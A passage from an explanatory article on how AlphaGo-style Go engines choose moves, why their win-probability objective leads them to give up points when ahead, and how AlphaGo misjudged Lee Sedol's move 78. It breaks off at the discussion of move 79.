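# Win-probability objectives and odd play in AlphaGo-style Go engines

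## How AlphaGo-style engines choose moves, and two ways their play can go wrong

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, developed AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind never released the program, but its papers gave enough detail for other programmers to build engines (programs that choose moves) with the same design, and several of these are free to run.

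AlphaGo and most of the engines modelled on it have a *win-probability objective*, which means that their training and search reward only winning or losing, so a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. These engines became stronger than any human, but some of their moves looked odd. They gave away points when they were ahead and played desperate moves when they were losing. AlphaGo misjudged the one game it lost to Lee, and later engines misread ladders, a capturing sequence that beginners learn early. Moves like these could occur because the objective left the engine free to play them or because the engine misjudged the position. Telling the two causes apart requires some knowledge of how Go players count a game and how the engines pick a move.

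### The rules that matter here

Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, with Black going first. Stones never move, but they can be captured and removed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points is permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Players call a group dead if it can neither escape nor make such a shape, even while its stones are still on the board.

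Two consecutive passes end the game. Under Chinese rules, which applied in AlphaGo's matches, each side then counts the points its stones occupy plus the empty points they surround, called its territory. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives bonus points called *komi*, 7.5 in these matches. The half point rules out draws. Suppose Black finishes with 184 points and White with 177. Komi raises White's total to 184.5, so White wins by half a point. If one of White's points had gone to Black instead, Black would have won by 1.5 points, 185 to 183.5. The *margin* is the difference between the final scores, including komi.

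Human players usually agree at the end of a game which stones are dead and remove them without playing out the capture. Engines mostly train under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone left on the board as alive, so a player who wants credit for dead stones has to capture them before passing.

Many games end before the count because a player who sees no hope of winning resigns. A resigned game has no winning margin. AlphaGo won four of its five formal games against Fan Hui by resignation and the other by 2.5 points. Players of unequal strength can even out a game with a handicap, in which the weaker player takes Black and places several stones before White's first move.

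### From the reward to the move

AlphaGo's training gave a reward only at the end of a game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, regardless of the margin. If an engine wins with probability *p*, its expected reward is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so raising the expected reward means raising the chance of winning. AlphaGo resigned when the value of its best move fell below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

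AlphaGo relied mainly on two neural networks to evaluate moves and positions. The *policy network* assigns each legal move a prior probability, which guides the search toward promising moves. DeepMind trained it to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players on an online server. The most accurate version matched the human choice 57% of the time in positions outside its training data. The team then refined a copy through games against earlier versions of itself, making moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less so. The refined copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games, but the search worked better with the original. Silver and colleagues thought this was probably because humans choose among a varied set of promising moves, while the refined copy had concentrated on a single best one.

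The *value network* estimates the chance of winning from a position. DeepMind first trained it to predict the eventual winner using complete human games, but it memorised the results, with a squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained it on one position from each of 30 million separate games that the refined policy network had played against itself. The two errors were then nearly equal, at about 0.23.

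The value network therefore only approximates the true value of a position, which is the result under perfect play by both sides. DeepMind substituted the average result when the refined policy network plays both sides, and the value network approximates that average. Both steps can introduce errors. The network also learned only from games with a komi of 7.5, so the team kept komi at 7.5 even in handicap games.

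Neither network chooses the move by itself. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) explores likely lines of play, averages their estimated values and picks the most visited move. The search grows a tree of positions from the current one. For every move *a* in the tree it stores the prior P(a), the number of visits so far N(a), and the average value Q(a) of the lines that went through the move, on the scale from −1 to +1. Each simulation starts at the current position and works its way down, taking at every step the move with the highest total of

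Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus that grows with the move's prior and shrinks as visits to that move increase.

When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position with both the value network and a rollout, which is a fast game played to the end by a much simpler policy. This policy picks a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full policy network. AlphaGo gave the two evaluations equal weight, and this mixture won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them. AlphaGo then uses the result to update the averages and visit counts along the path the simulation took. After the last simulation, it plays the move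 with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, because a few freak results can distort an average more easily than a visit count.

In an example with invented numbers, c is 1 and a position has had 100 visits. Move A has a prior of 0.5, 80 visits and an average of 0.10, so its bonus is 0.5 × 10 / 81, or 0.06, and its total is 0.16. Move B has a prior of 0.2, 20 visits and an average of 0.05, for a total of just under 0.15. The next visit goes to A. A third move, C, has a prior of 0.001 and no visits. If its unknown average is counted as zero, its total is 0.01. As long as A's average stays at 0.10, C will not get its first visit until the position has had more than 10,000, so a shorter search would miss C even if it were the winning move.

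This procedure ignores the margin of victory. The program counts the whole board at the end of every rollout but records only who won. Such an engine can distinguish a 60% chance of winning from a 55% chance, but it has almost no basis for choosing among moves that are all almost certain to win, regardless of how much territory each one gives up.

### The family of engines

The AlphaGo that beat Lee was similar in design to the one that beat Fan Hui, but it had larger networks and a value network trained on fast games AlphaGo played against itself. A third version, AlphaGo Master, beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Later that year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, presented AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned entirely from self-play, without human games.

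AlphaGo Zero merged the policy and value networks into one network with two outputs and dropped the rollouts, but kept the selection rule. After each game, training moved the priors towards the proportions in which the search had visited the moves, and moved the value estimate towards the actual result, still scored as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The first AlphaGo's networks received precomputed facts about the board, including whether a ladder would work, while AlphaGo Zero's network received only the stones, the recent history and whose turn it was. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0, and Master by 89 to 11.

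Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, released Leela Zero, an open copy of that paper's method, in October 2017, within days of the paper. Volunteers ran the training games on their own computers until the project ended in February 2021. Facebook trained another replication, ELF OpenGo, on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks. KataGo followed in 2019. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 processors, using about a fiftieth of the computation. KataGo trains with many values of komi and several board sizes, and its network predicts the final margin as well as the winner. Its objective also differs from that of the other engines, because its search gives some weight to points.

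| Engine | Makers and period | Learned from | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches) | DeepMind, 2015–2016 | Human games, then self-play | Win or loss |
| AlphaGo Master | DeepMind, January 2017 | Human games, then self-play | Win or loss |
| AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind, 2017 | Self-play from random moves | Win or loss |
| Leela Zero | Pascutto and volunteers, 2017–2021 | Self-play, with some games from ELF networks | Win or loss |
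| ELF OpenGo | Facebook, paper in 2019 | Self-play | Win or loss |
| KataGo | Wu, later with volunteers, since 2019 | Self-play | Win or loss, plus a smaller term for the margin |

Leela Zero trained partly on games from ELF's networks, so a weakness that appears in both does not count as two independent findings. Apart from KataGo, these engines are now of historical interest. KataGo has changed a great deal, with a new release as recently as August 2026 and networks much larger than those of 2019, so a fault in a 2019 network may be absent from a current one.

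### Specification effects and capability gaps

A *specification effect* is behaviour that a perfect player pursuing the stated objective might also show, because the objective permits or rewards it. For example, an engine may win by half a point when it could have won by twenty, because its objective doesn't reward a larger margin. A *capability gap* is behaviour that fails by the engine's own objective because its networks or search evaluated the position wrongly, as when an engine overlooks the capture of a large group and loses the game.

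A specification effect does not imply that the specification is faulty. Under the rules of Go, the player with more points wins, and a larger margin brings no extra reward. Silver and colleagues wrote that self-play adjusts the policy network towards "the correct goal of winning games", which is hard to dispute as a reading of the rules. Anyone who argues that the objective was wrong has to identify the people whose wishes it left out.

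An engine that maximizes only its win probability ignores the margin of victory, which matters to some users. Spectators tend to read the margin as a sign of how close a game was, so such an engine will mislead them. Students reviewing their games want to know which of two winning moves was better, but the engine may rate both at 99%. In handicap games, the engine plays White and starts far behind, so it rates nearly every move as losing, when White needs to win back ground a few points at a time. Wu added points to KataGo's objective for "human game analysis and handicap game play". Some earlier Go programs had handled lopsided positions by shifting komi inside the search, a technique called dynamic komi. AlphaGo did not use it. DeepMind's aim was to beat champions in even games, and maximizing win probability was enough for that.

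Two tests help to sort the cases. The first, the perfect-player test, is whether a flawless player with the same objective could behave in the same way. Perfect play has an exact definition in Go. A finished game is worth its result, +1 or −1, and any earlier position is worth the best result that the player to move can force against perfect play. With a komi of 7.5 there are no draws, so every position is worth exactly +1 or −1, and a perfect player never has a 70% chance of winning. In a won position, all the moves that keep the win are worth the same. Giving up ten points therefore passes the test as long as the player still wins.

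In lost positions, the perfect-player test rules out no moves, because every move is worth −1 and a perfect player might play any of them, even a plain blunder. But real opponents make mistakes, and some moves give them more chances to do so than others. An engine that wastes those chances is, in practice, doing badly by its own objective, even though its moves pass the test.

Nobody knows what perfect play on the full board looks like. A program solved the 5 by 5 board in 2002, but the 19 by 19 game has about 250 legal moves a turn for some 150 turns. In practice, people have to judge an engine's moves using a stronger engine, a much longer search, or positions so late in the game that a person can work them out by counting.

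The removal test classifies a behaviour by what makes it stop. If changing only the objective stops it, that points to a specification effect, whereas if more training, a longer search or better input stops it while the reward remains +1 or −1, that points to a capability gap. In theory, MCTS converges on optimal play given unlimited simulations, so errors of judgement should shrink as the search grows. But that play is optimal for the win/loss reward, under which all winning moves are tied. A longer search may change which of them the engine picks, but the reward still doesn't favour larger wins.

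The removal test is hard to apply because engine builders rarely change one thing at a time. KataGo, for example, uses the score in two ways. Its search rewards a higher score, and its network learns to predict the margin and the final owner of every point on the board. Wu trained a version without these predictions, and it needed about 1.65 times as much computation to reach the same strength. His explanation is that a win or loss alone doesn't show which part of the board decided the game, while a map of ownership shows where the network's predictions were wrong. So if KataGo avoids a mistake that Leela Zero makes, the cause may be better learning rather than the search's reward for a higher score.

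An objective can also produce a capability gap indirectly. Once a game is clearly decided, the network can learn almost nothing more from a win/loss reward. AlphaGo Zero's self-play saved computation by resigning such games, except for a random 10% that it played out to check the resignation threshold, so the network saw few positions from the late stages of one-sided games. KataGo plays its training games to the end, though with less search and fewer recorded positions once one side is nearly certain to win. Wu argues that the network still learns from these stages because KataGo also rewards points. If a win-probability engine misjudges a lopsided endgame, the immediate cause is its network, but the network lacks experience with such positions partly because of the objective.

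## Giving up points when ahead

On 23 May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, by half a point. It was the first of their three games at the Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China, and AlphaGo won the other two by resignation. Ke had Black and finished seven points ahead on the board, so White's 7.5-point komi decided the game.

Strong players who followed the game thought it was less close than the half-point result suggests. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank (9 dan) who was commenting in English, judged that AlphaGo led from fairly early on, according to Garlock (2017) in *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match*. In *AlphaGo vs Ke Jie Game discussion*, Uberdude, a British 4-dan amateur, wrote that AlphaGo had been further ahead and had played a soft, safe endgame. Another user of that forum noted that estimates from DeepZenGo,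 a Japanese engine, favoured AlphaGo from the start and put its chances of winning close to 100% by the endgame, though that percentage gives little indication of the size of the lead.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, explained the result at the press conference by saying that AlphaGo maximizes its probability of winning rather than its margin. VentureBeat quotes him as adding that it always takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk".

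A *slack move* gives up points without changing who wins. Hassabis's statement accounts for slack moves that give up points to reduce risk, which a win-probability objective rewards. When every candidate move wins, an engine can also give up points for no benefit, because the objective neither rewards nor penalizes the loss.

### How often AlphaGo gave points away

Redmond had noticed the habit before the match with Ke. In AGA E-Journal's *Redmond’s AlphaGo-AlphaGo commentaries launched* (2017), he praised much of AlphaGo Master's play in its 60 online games, but it disturbed him that the program kept giving up points late in the game and won by the smallest possible margin.

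The results of those games support only part of this. *AlphaGo*, an archive of game records on the website of the Dutch research institute CWI, shows that 45 of Master's 60 opponents resigned and one ran out of time. Of the 14 games that went to a count, Master won two by half a point, six by 1.5 or 2.5 points, and six by between 4.5 and 7.5. These margins make narrow wins look more typical of Master than they were, because players who are far behind usually resign, which leaves mostly the closer games to count.

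DeepMind probably did not set AlphaGo to win narrowly, since the same figures show that Master won by 5.5 points as often as by 1.5 in its counted games. Diana Koszegi, a professional player, found it hard to believe that bad endgame moves could improve AlphaGo's chances, and she suspected that DeepMind had set it to win by a point or so. She reported that Lee Sedol had said something similar on Korean television, that the aim was to make amateurs think the game was close. Uberdude (2017), in *AlphaGo vs. AlphaGo*, quotes her remarks and disagrees.

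After the Wuzhen summit, DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. The archive lists every game as a resignation, but forum users counted some of the final positions and found that the winner was half a point ahead in most of them. An engine that estimates only its chance of winning will resign late in a game whether it is behind by half a point or by twenty, because both deficits are equally hopeless.

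Redmond thought that AlphaGo had "changed dramatically" between the online games and these, but it still gave up points. According to one viewer's summary of his video commentaries, the side that led by 1.5 or 2.5 points about twenty moves before the end often won by only half a point, but never lost the game as a result. The close scores alone prove little, since two copies of the same program should play close games. Not every winner gave up points. Bill Spight, an amateur player who studied the mathematics of the endgame, found no lost points at the end of game 31, though he found that each side had wasted a ko threat, a forcing move that players save for fights in which they take turns capturing a single stone.

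### Paying for safety

If one move keeps a ten-point lead and wins 97% of the time, and another keeps only a three-point lead but wins 99% of the time, an engine with a win-probability objective should choose the second. Human professionals often make the same choice when they are ahead.

A likely example comes from AlphaGo's game at Wuzhen against a team of five leading Chinese professionals. Near the end, according to the archive, the team tried a tricky move that might have gained a point or two. AlphaGo gave them much more than that, but it was so far ahead that this made no difference, and the team resigned.

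Uberdude discussed AlphaGo's unnecessary capture of three stones at the end of this game. AlphaGo could have kept more points by cutting off a stone near the corner, but it would then have had to win a race between two groups to capture each other. Winning the race would later have required a throw-in, the sacrifice of a stone inside the opponent's position. Uberdude suggested that in some simulated continuations the policy network would not choose the throw-in, and AlphaGo would lose the race and the game. After capturing the three stones, AlphaGo did not lose in any continuation.

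The search averages over the lines it explores, so a few lines with a missing throw-in are enough to lower the value of the cut. If 2% of the lines lost and the rest won, the cut would average 0.96 on the scale from −1 to +1. The capture would average 1.00, so the search would favour it.

Go has no randomness or hidden information, so the 2% in this example measures how often the simulated play goes wrong, and a perfect player would see no risk in the cut. AlphaGo's capture still passes the perfect-player test because it kept the win. But AlphaGo preferred the capture because of weak moves in the simulations, and a longer search should weaken that preference by concentrating on the line with the throw-in. AlphaGo gave up the points because its objective placed little value on them and a small capability gap made the cut look risky.

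### Indifference among winning moves

Many slack moves don't make the win any safer. Redmond's winners who let a lead of 2.5 points shrink to half a point gained nothing in return. In 2016, after the match with Lee Sedol, the forum user yamiyodare wrote in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* that AlphaGo may rate several winning moves at 100% and have no way to tell which wins by more. The post proposed then consulting another value network, trained with a komi less favourable to AlphaGo, so that the tied moves would get different ratings below 100%.

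A simple model shows how the ties arise. Let the chance of winning depend only on the lead in points, with komi included:

win probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × lead))

A lead of zero gives a 50% chance of winning, and β sets how steeply that chance rises as the lead grows. The engine in *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) is built around a curve of this form. With β = 1, how much a three-point mistake lowers the chance of winning depends greatly on the engine's lead at the time.

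| Lead before | Lead after | Win probability before | Win probability after | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 0.9999997 | 0.999994 | 0.000006 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.999994 | 0.99988 | 0.0001 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.99988 | 0.9975 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.9975 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.818 | 0.182 | 0.64 |

To a human counting the board, three points are worth the same whatever the score. On this curve, losing three points lowers the win probability about 100,000 times as much when it turns a narrow lead into a narrow deficit as when it cuts a lead from 15 to 12.

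A difference of 0.000006 is far smaller than the noise in an engine's estimates. Suppose a search compared two moves using only rollouts, with 10,000 from each, and one move kept a lead of 15 while the other kept a lead of 12. The expected number of losses would be 0.003 after the better move and 0.06 after the worse one, so in most searches both moves would win all 10,000 rollouts. The expected gap would reach two standard errors only after roughly 750,000 rollouts per move. A value network approximates the win probability without counting rollout wins, but its errors are also much larger than a few parts in a million.

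If Q(a) is the same for every move, AlphaGo's search sends the next visit to the move with the highest P(a) / (1 + N(a)), where P(a) is the policy network's prior for the move and N(a) is its visit count. Visits then build up in proportion to the priors, and the engine plays the move with the highest prior, even if another move would gain more points. A prior learned from human games should still lean towards ordinary endgame moves, because human players usually take the points on offer. AlphaGo Zero doesn't learn from human games. Its training moves the priors towards the visit counts of earlier searches, and in a decided game those counts reflect little except earlier priors.

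The value β = 1 is only an illustration. The true curve steepens as the game goes on and fewer things can still go wrong. In earlier work on a 7 by 7 board, Morandin and colleagues found that their network's estimate of β rose above 5 at or near the end of the game. With β = 5, a mistake that cuts a lead from 6 points to 3 lowers the win probability by about 0.0000003, compared with 0.045 in the table. Once an engine can read out the rest of the game, the curve is practically a step function, which fits what Redmond saw twenty moves from the end. A perfect player can read out the whole game from the first move, so its curve is a step function throughout.

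Morandin and colleagues liken the flat part of the curve to the "vanishing gradient" problem in training neural networks, where the slope used to guide learning is too close to zero to be useful. The curve's slope is β × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the win probability. It approaches zero when *p* is near 0 as well as when it is near 1, so an engine that is far behind has similar trouble ranking its moves.

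### A blind comparison on a small board

In July 2019 Morandin and colleagues tried to measure how many points a win-probability engine gives away. AlphaGo was unavailable, so they compared a Leela Zero network with SAI, an offshoot of Leela Zero whose search can discount its lead so that it keeps trying for points. Each engine played 200 games as White on a 9 by 9 board against the same weaker SAI network, which the team placed above strong amateurs but below professionals. Leela Zero won all 200 and SAI won 194.

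The team randomly selected 20 wins by each engine, shuffled the 40 game records and replaced the engines' names with codes. Two strong amateurs, ranked 4 dan and 3 dan, independently estimated the final score of each game and noted whether the winner had played any suboptimal moves.

Leela Zero won by an estimated average of 6.3 points and SAI by 16.0. The scores are estimates because engines usually resign before the count, but the two assessors differed by only about 1.5 points on average. In the 32 games where both considered their scores reliable, the averages were 6.0 and 15.0. The assessors found no suboptimal move by the winner in 11 of the 20 Leela Zero games, compared with 18 of the 20 SAI games. With only 20 games per engine, the evidence for this difference is weaker (*p* = 0.013) than the evidence for the difference in margins (*p* < 0.001).

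Leela Zero had the smaller margins but was the stronger engine. It won 359 of 400 games against SAI, which was using the same points-seeking setting. General weakness therefore can't explain Leela Zero's slack moves.

The name "Leela Zero" is slightly misleading here, because the network tested was an "unofficial" one for 9 by 9 Go, as Morandin, Amato and colleagues note in the 2020 conference version of *SAI*. The 2019 preprint had called it recent and very strong, citing a comment on Leela Zero's public issue tracker in a footnote. The test therefore provides no direct evidence about the official networks, which Leela Zero's volunteers trained for the full board. A 16-point margin on a board of 81 points also can't be applied to a board of 361.

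This comparison is an imperfect removal test, because the two engines had different networks and training as well as different aims. In a cleaner test from the same paper, three strong SAI networks played White against the same weak opponent, first with the search set only to win and then with the setting from the blind test. Their average margin in the games they won rose from 7.5 points to 16.6, while their win rate fell only slightly, from 97.2% to 96.5%. The networks were identical in both conditions, so the extra points must come from the change in the search objective. Morandin and colleagues also used the win-only setting in matches against two human experts, and noticed that SAI itself then played suboptimal moves. These results are good evidence that engines give up points when ahead mainly because of how their objective is specified, at least on the small board.

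### Points as insurance

Spight doubted that slack moves are harmless. In the thread yamiyodare started, he objected that a player who makes small moves in a winning position may later make an error larger than the remaining margin. A perfect player would not face this risk, but an engine that makes mistakes might need the points it has given away. If so, its slack moves lower its probability of winning, which is what it is designed to maximize.

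Suppose an engine believes that it leads by 10.5 points, but it has misjudged a group and its lead will shrink by 8. It still wins by 2.5 if it keeps its other points, but loses by 1.5 if it has given up 4 that it seemed able to spare. Keeping extra points protects only against errors of moderate size. If an engine unexpectedly loses a group of twenty stones, its margin falls by at least 40 points, because each of those twenty points goes to the opponent, and careful endgame play will rarely make up for that.

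Someone in the thread replied that the estimate of winning chances already includes the risk of later mistakes. This is partly true, because when simulated lines go wrong, as in the team game, the average falls and the engine plays more safely. But Spight answered that the estimate has its own error. If the networks misjudge a group in every line the search explores, the average doesn't fall, and the engine gives away points it needs.

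Other players defended the moves as ordinary caution. One pointed out that professionals also reduce uncertainty when they are ahead, and another said it is reasonable to give up a few points for a simple position in which the opponent has no surprising moves left. These arguments justify giving up points only when doing so makes the win safer, and Spight thought that many of the programs' endgame moves looked silly rather than safe. He gave a minor example from AlphaGo, which late in game 5 against Lee chose a move worth one point when another was worth 1.25. He called this only a misstep, since AlphaGo still won and may not have lost even a point by it.

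Later in the same thread, lightvector, the online name of David Wu, who went on to write KataGo, gave Spight the fullest answer. He conceded that the danger was real, because Zen, the predecessor of DeepZenGo, and other engines had lost games this way when they played at strong amateur level. They overestimated their position in some part of the board. The error did not matter while they were well ahead, but they gave up points elsewhere until it did. Uberdude added a case from when Zen was already playing at top professional level. Zen led the Korean professional Park Junghwan by about the value of komi, then lost part of the lead, probably through slack moves. Near the end it misjudged some dead stones, and confusion over the scoring rules made matters worse.

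But lightvector argued that slack never loses a game by itself. The engine must also have wrongly evaluated the points as unnecessary for winning, or it would have played to keep them. Correcting that error prevents the loss as surely as keeping the points would, and he thought it much easier. It also makes the engine stronger in other positions. Programmers had also found that engines built to maximize wins were far stronger than engines that maximized any measure of expected points yet devised. He concluded that a programmer who wants only a stronger engine never needs to work on its silly endgame moves.

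This is a persuasive account of where to direct effort, but slack moves still contribute to losses. In a game like Zen's, removing either the slack or the misjudgement would save the game. The misjudgement is a capability gap, while the slack results from how the objective is specified, and the objective lets the two combine. How often they combine depends on how many moderate misjudgements an engine still makes. Master's 60 straight wins suggest that it made very few against human opponents, though stronger opposition may have exposed one. In AGA E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017), Redmond described a game in which Master seemed to be "closing up shop" as it had against humans, and he suspected that it might have misread a sequence of 60 moves.

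If extra points protect an engine from its own mistakes, an engine that collects more of them when ahead should win more often. SAI's games allow a rough test of this, because Morandin and colleagues tried a mild points-seeking setting that switched on only when SAI rated its chances above 50%. Against the weak opponent, SAI won 97.7% of its games as White and 96.3% as Black with this setting, compared with 97.2% for both colours when it played only to win. Neither difference was statistically significant. When the networks played against themselves, White's share of wins fell from 69.2% to 64.2%, a significant drop, while Black's rose insignificantly from 30.0% to 31.7%. The setting increased average winning margins in every case, but the extra points did not measurably protect SAI from its mistakes.

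That result is evidence against trading safety for points, but less clearly against Spight's argument. SAI's setting makes the engine underestimate its lead, so it may take risks to win more points, whereas Spight's argument requires only that an engine keep points when doing so doesn't lower its chance of winning. Another user in the thread, uPWarrior, proposed a rule closer to Spight's idea, in which the engine chooses the move with the larger margin whenever it lowers the estimated chance of winning by less than some tiny amount, such as 0.01%. The extra points would serve as a buffer against blind spots. A third participant, mitsun, expected that giving the score some weight would do little harm to an engine's win rate, but doubted it would help.

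## Lee Sedol's move 78 and AlphaGo's misjudgement of game 4

Lee Sedol lost the first three games of his match against AlphaGo and won the fourth, in Seoul on 13 March 2016. It was the only formal game AlphaGo lost to a human. AlphaGo's slack moves gave up points that it turned out not to need, but in this game it was ahead and lost because it misjudged a fight in the centre of the board.

### The wedge and the reply

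AlphaGo played Black. The first 11 moves were the same as in game 2, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016), and AlphaGo then built a large framework in the centre. A framework is a loose ring of stones around an area that will become territory unless the opponent lives inside it or breaks out. Since game 2, Lee had been taking territory early and invading late, so far without success. Go Magic's *The Story of AlphaGo* puts AlphaGo's lead before move 78 at roughly ten points.

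Lee played move 78 at L11 (column L, row 11), between black stones at K11 and M11. Players call this a wedge because it threatens to split the stones on either side. The diagram in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016) shows two empty points next to the new stone, L10 below it and L12 above. A black stone at L10 would have threatened to capture it on the next move. AlphaGo instead played move 79 at K10, diagonally below the wedge, and Lee's white stones in the centre eventually broke out.

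Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that move 79 was a mistake and that AlphaGo had only realised this around move 87. He then clarified that he meant the output of the value network, which was "around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87" (NPR, 2016). Eight moves, four by each side, therefore passed before the estimate fell. AlphaGo never recovered, and after a run of strange moves it resigned at move 180.

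### Whether the wedge worked

Michael Redmond called move 78 "really brilliant" after the game, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). By the next day he had reviewed the game carefully and was convinced that the move did not work, meaning Black could have answered it and stayed ahead. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) adds that senior members of the DeepMind team were still trying to understand AlphaGo's reply. They had gone over the key points with Redmond after the game and again at breakfast.

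Several other professionals reached the same conclusion. Kim Myungwan (9 dan) and Zhang Dongyue (5 dan) found no good continuation for White if Black answered at L10. An Younggil (8 dan) posted what he considered Black's strongest line, which begins with L10, and Cho Hyeyeon (9 dan) wrote that the wedge failed even though it exploited several weaknesses at once. The Chinese professional Gu Li reportedly called the wedge a divine move. But the forum user Solomon, who collected most of these opinions in apetresc's thread, checked Gu's broadcast and Ke Jie's and found that neither covered L10.

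L10 was easier to confirm afterwards than to find during the game. An said he had not seen it while watching. Lee told the press conference that he had searched hard for another move at 78 and found none, and that the praise for L10 bewildered him.

Some amateurs thought that White still had chances after L10. In one line from the thread, White reduces Black's territory at the top by about 10 points and gains about 15 on the right, leaving a difficult but playable game. Apetresc wondered whether White's best result was a ko (a fight over a single stone), which Black would probably win because Black had more ko threats. So even if the wedge did not work, White might have been behind after L10 but still able to play on. Solomon first called the wedge a bluff but retracted the word, because a bluff means passing over a sounder move and Lee had nothing better.

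Analysis with later engines supports the view that Black could have held on, but it leaves some doubt about which move lost the game. In *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero* (2018), a forum user set up the position after the wedge and let Leela Zero play both sides, and Black won. As another user understood it, however, Leela Zero did not find L10 either. A version of the thread under the same title on a second forum reports that Leela Zero's first replies for Black matched AlphaGo's even after a million simulations. The two engines diverged only at move 83, where AlphaGo had played N8. Leela Zero's top choice there was L15 for the first 1.7 million simulations, then L14.

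This result may mean that K10 was good enough to win, in which case AlphaGo made its losing mistake at or near move 83. Alternatively, Leela Zero may have misread the centre in the same way as AlphaGo and then failed to punish the error as White, since the same network chose the moves for both colours. KataGo's analysis is much stronger evidence. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review on a site that analyses games with KataGo, reports that the engine copes with move 78 and keeps a comfortable lead in the continuation.

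Which move was AlphaGo's mistake makes little difference to the classification. Kirby, a user in apetresc's thread, observed that if the wedge had no refutation, AlphaGo must have made its mistake earlier. If K10 still won, it made the mistake later. The professionals and the engines both put Black ahead before the wedge, and Black lost, so at some point AlphaGo turned a won position into a lost one. A perfect player with a win-probability objective would never do that, so the loss fails the perfect-player test.

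### Why the search hardly examined the wedge

DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* states that move 78 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Hassabis had told BBC radio something similar just after the game. The figure presumably comes from the policy network, so it is an estimate of how likely a strong human was to play the move, not of how good the move was.

In the search, however, the forecast also decides how much attention a move receives, through the bonus in the selection rule. Silver and colleagues list the exploration constant c as 5 for the version that played Fan Hui. For a move *a* with no visits, the bonus is

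5 × P(a) × √N

where N is the total number of visits to all moves from the position. Suppose the search treats the wedge as 0.2 worse than White's best-looking move, which is a difference of ten percentage points in the chance of winning. With a prior of 0.0001, the bonus makes up the difference when 0.0005 × √N reaches 0.2. That requires √N = 400, or N = 160,000. (The favourite has a bonus of its own, but after so many visits it is small enough to ignore.) The waiting time grows with the square of the rarity, so a move ten times less likely has to wait a hundred times longer.

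| Prior | Simulations of the position before the first visit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16,000,000 |

Only simulations that reach the position after move 77 count towards these totals. According to the British Go Association, Hassabis put AlphaGo's speed at 10,000 positions per second. If each position was one simulation, AlphaGo ran about 600,000 simulations in a typical minute of thinking, but while choosing move 77 it had to divide them among many possible moves. AlphaGo also searched while its opponent was thinking, and during Lee's turn every simulation started from the position after move 77. At that speed, the first visit would take only 16 seconds.

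One visit to the wedge achieves very little, because AlphaGo added the position after a move to its tree only once that move had received about 40 visits. Until then, the search could not compare replies such as K10 and L10. The bonus is divided by 1 + N(a), so if the gap stays at 0.2, the *k*th visit comes after 160,000 × *k*² simulations, which is 640,000 for the second visit. Five minutes of Lee's thinking time would have given the wedge four visits. Reaching 40 would take 256 million simulations, or about seven hours.

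These numbers are illustrative, because DeepMind has not published the settings of the version that played Lee. They also depend on details of the program, such as the value the search assigns to a move it has never visited, which Silver and colleagues don't specify. If that value was zero, halfway between a loss and a win, all of White's untried moves would have looked better than the tried ones, which averaged about −0.4 for White. The search would then have tried the wedge once almost immediately, and the long wait would have come before the second visit.

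The other detail has the opposite effect. AlphaGo applied a "softmax temperature" of 0.67 to the policy network's output before using it as a prior. In the usual sense of that term, a temperature below 1 makes likely moves more likely and unlikely moves less likely. If the raw output was 1 in 10,000, the prior in the search was closer to a few in a million, and the search would need on the order of a hundred million simulations to visit the move for the first time.

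The search can still find a move with a low prior. In game 2 AlphaGo played move 37, a famous and unexpected move on the right side, for which DeepMind gives the same figure of 1 in 10,000. The selection rule allows this when the gap is small. An untried move that trails the favourite by only 0.02 gets its first visit after 1,600 simulations. If the early visits turn out better than the alternatives, the search keeps returning to the move whatever its prior. Move 37 must have received a good evaluation soon after the search reached it.

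The search would probably not have rated the wedge highly even with more visits. The value network still gave Black about a 70% chance of winning after the wedge was played, so evaluating the same position earlier would have produced much the same number and would not have led the search to explore the move further. AlphaGo also did not need to prevent the wedge if L10 refutes it. The low prior explains why AlphaGo had not prepared for move 78, but not why it answered wrongly.

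### The error at move 79

Once Lee had played the wedge, its prior no longer mattered, because AlphaGo's next search started from the resulting position and all the simulations explored Black's replies.

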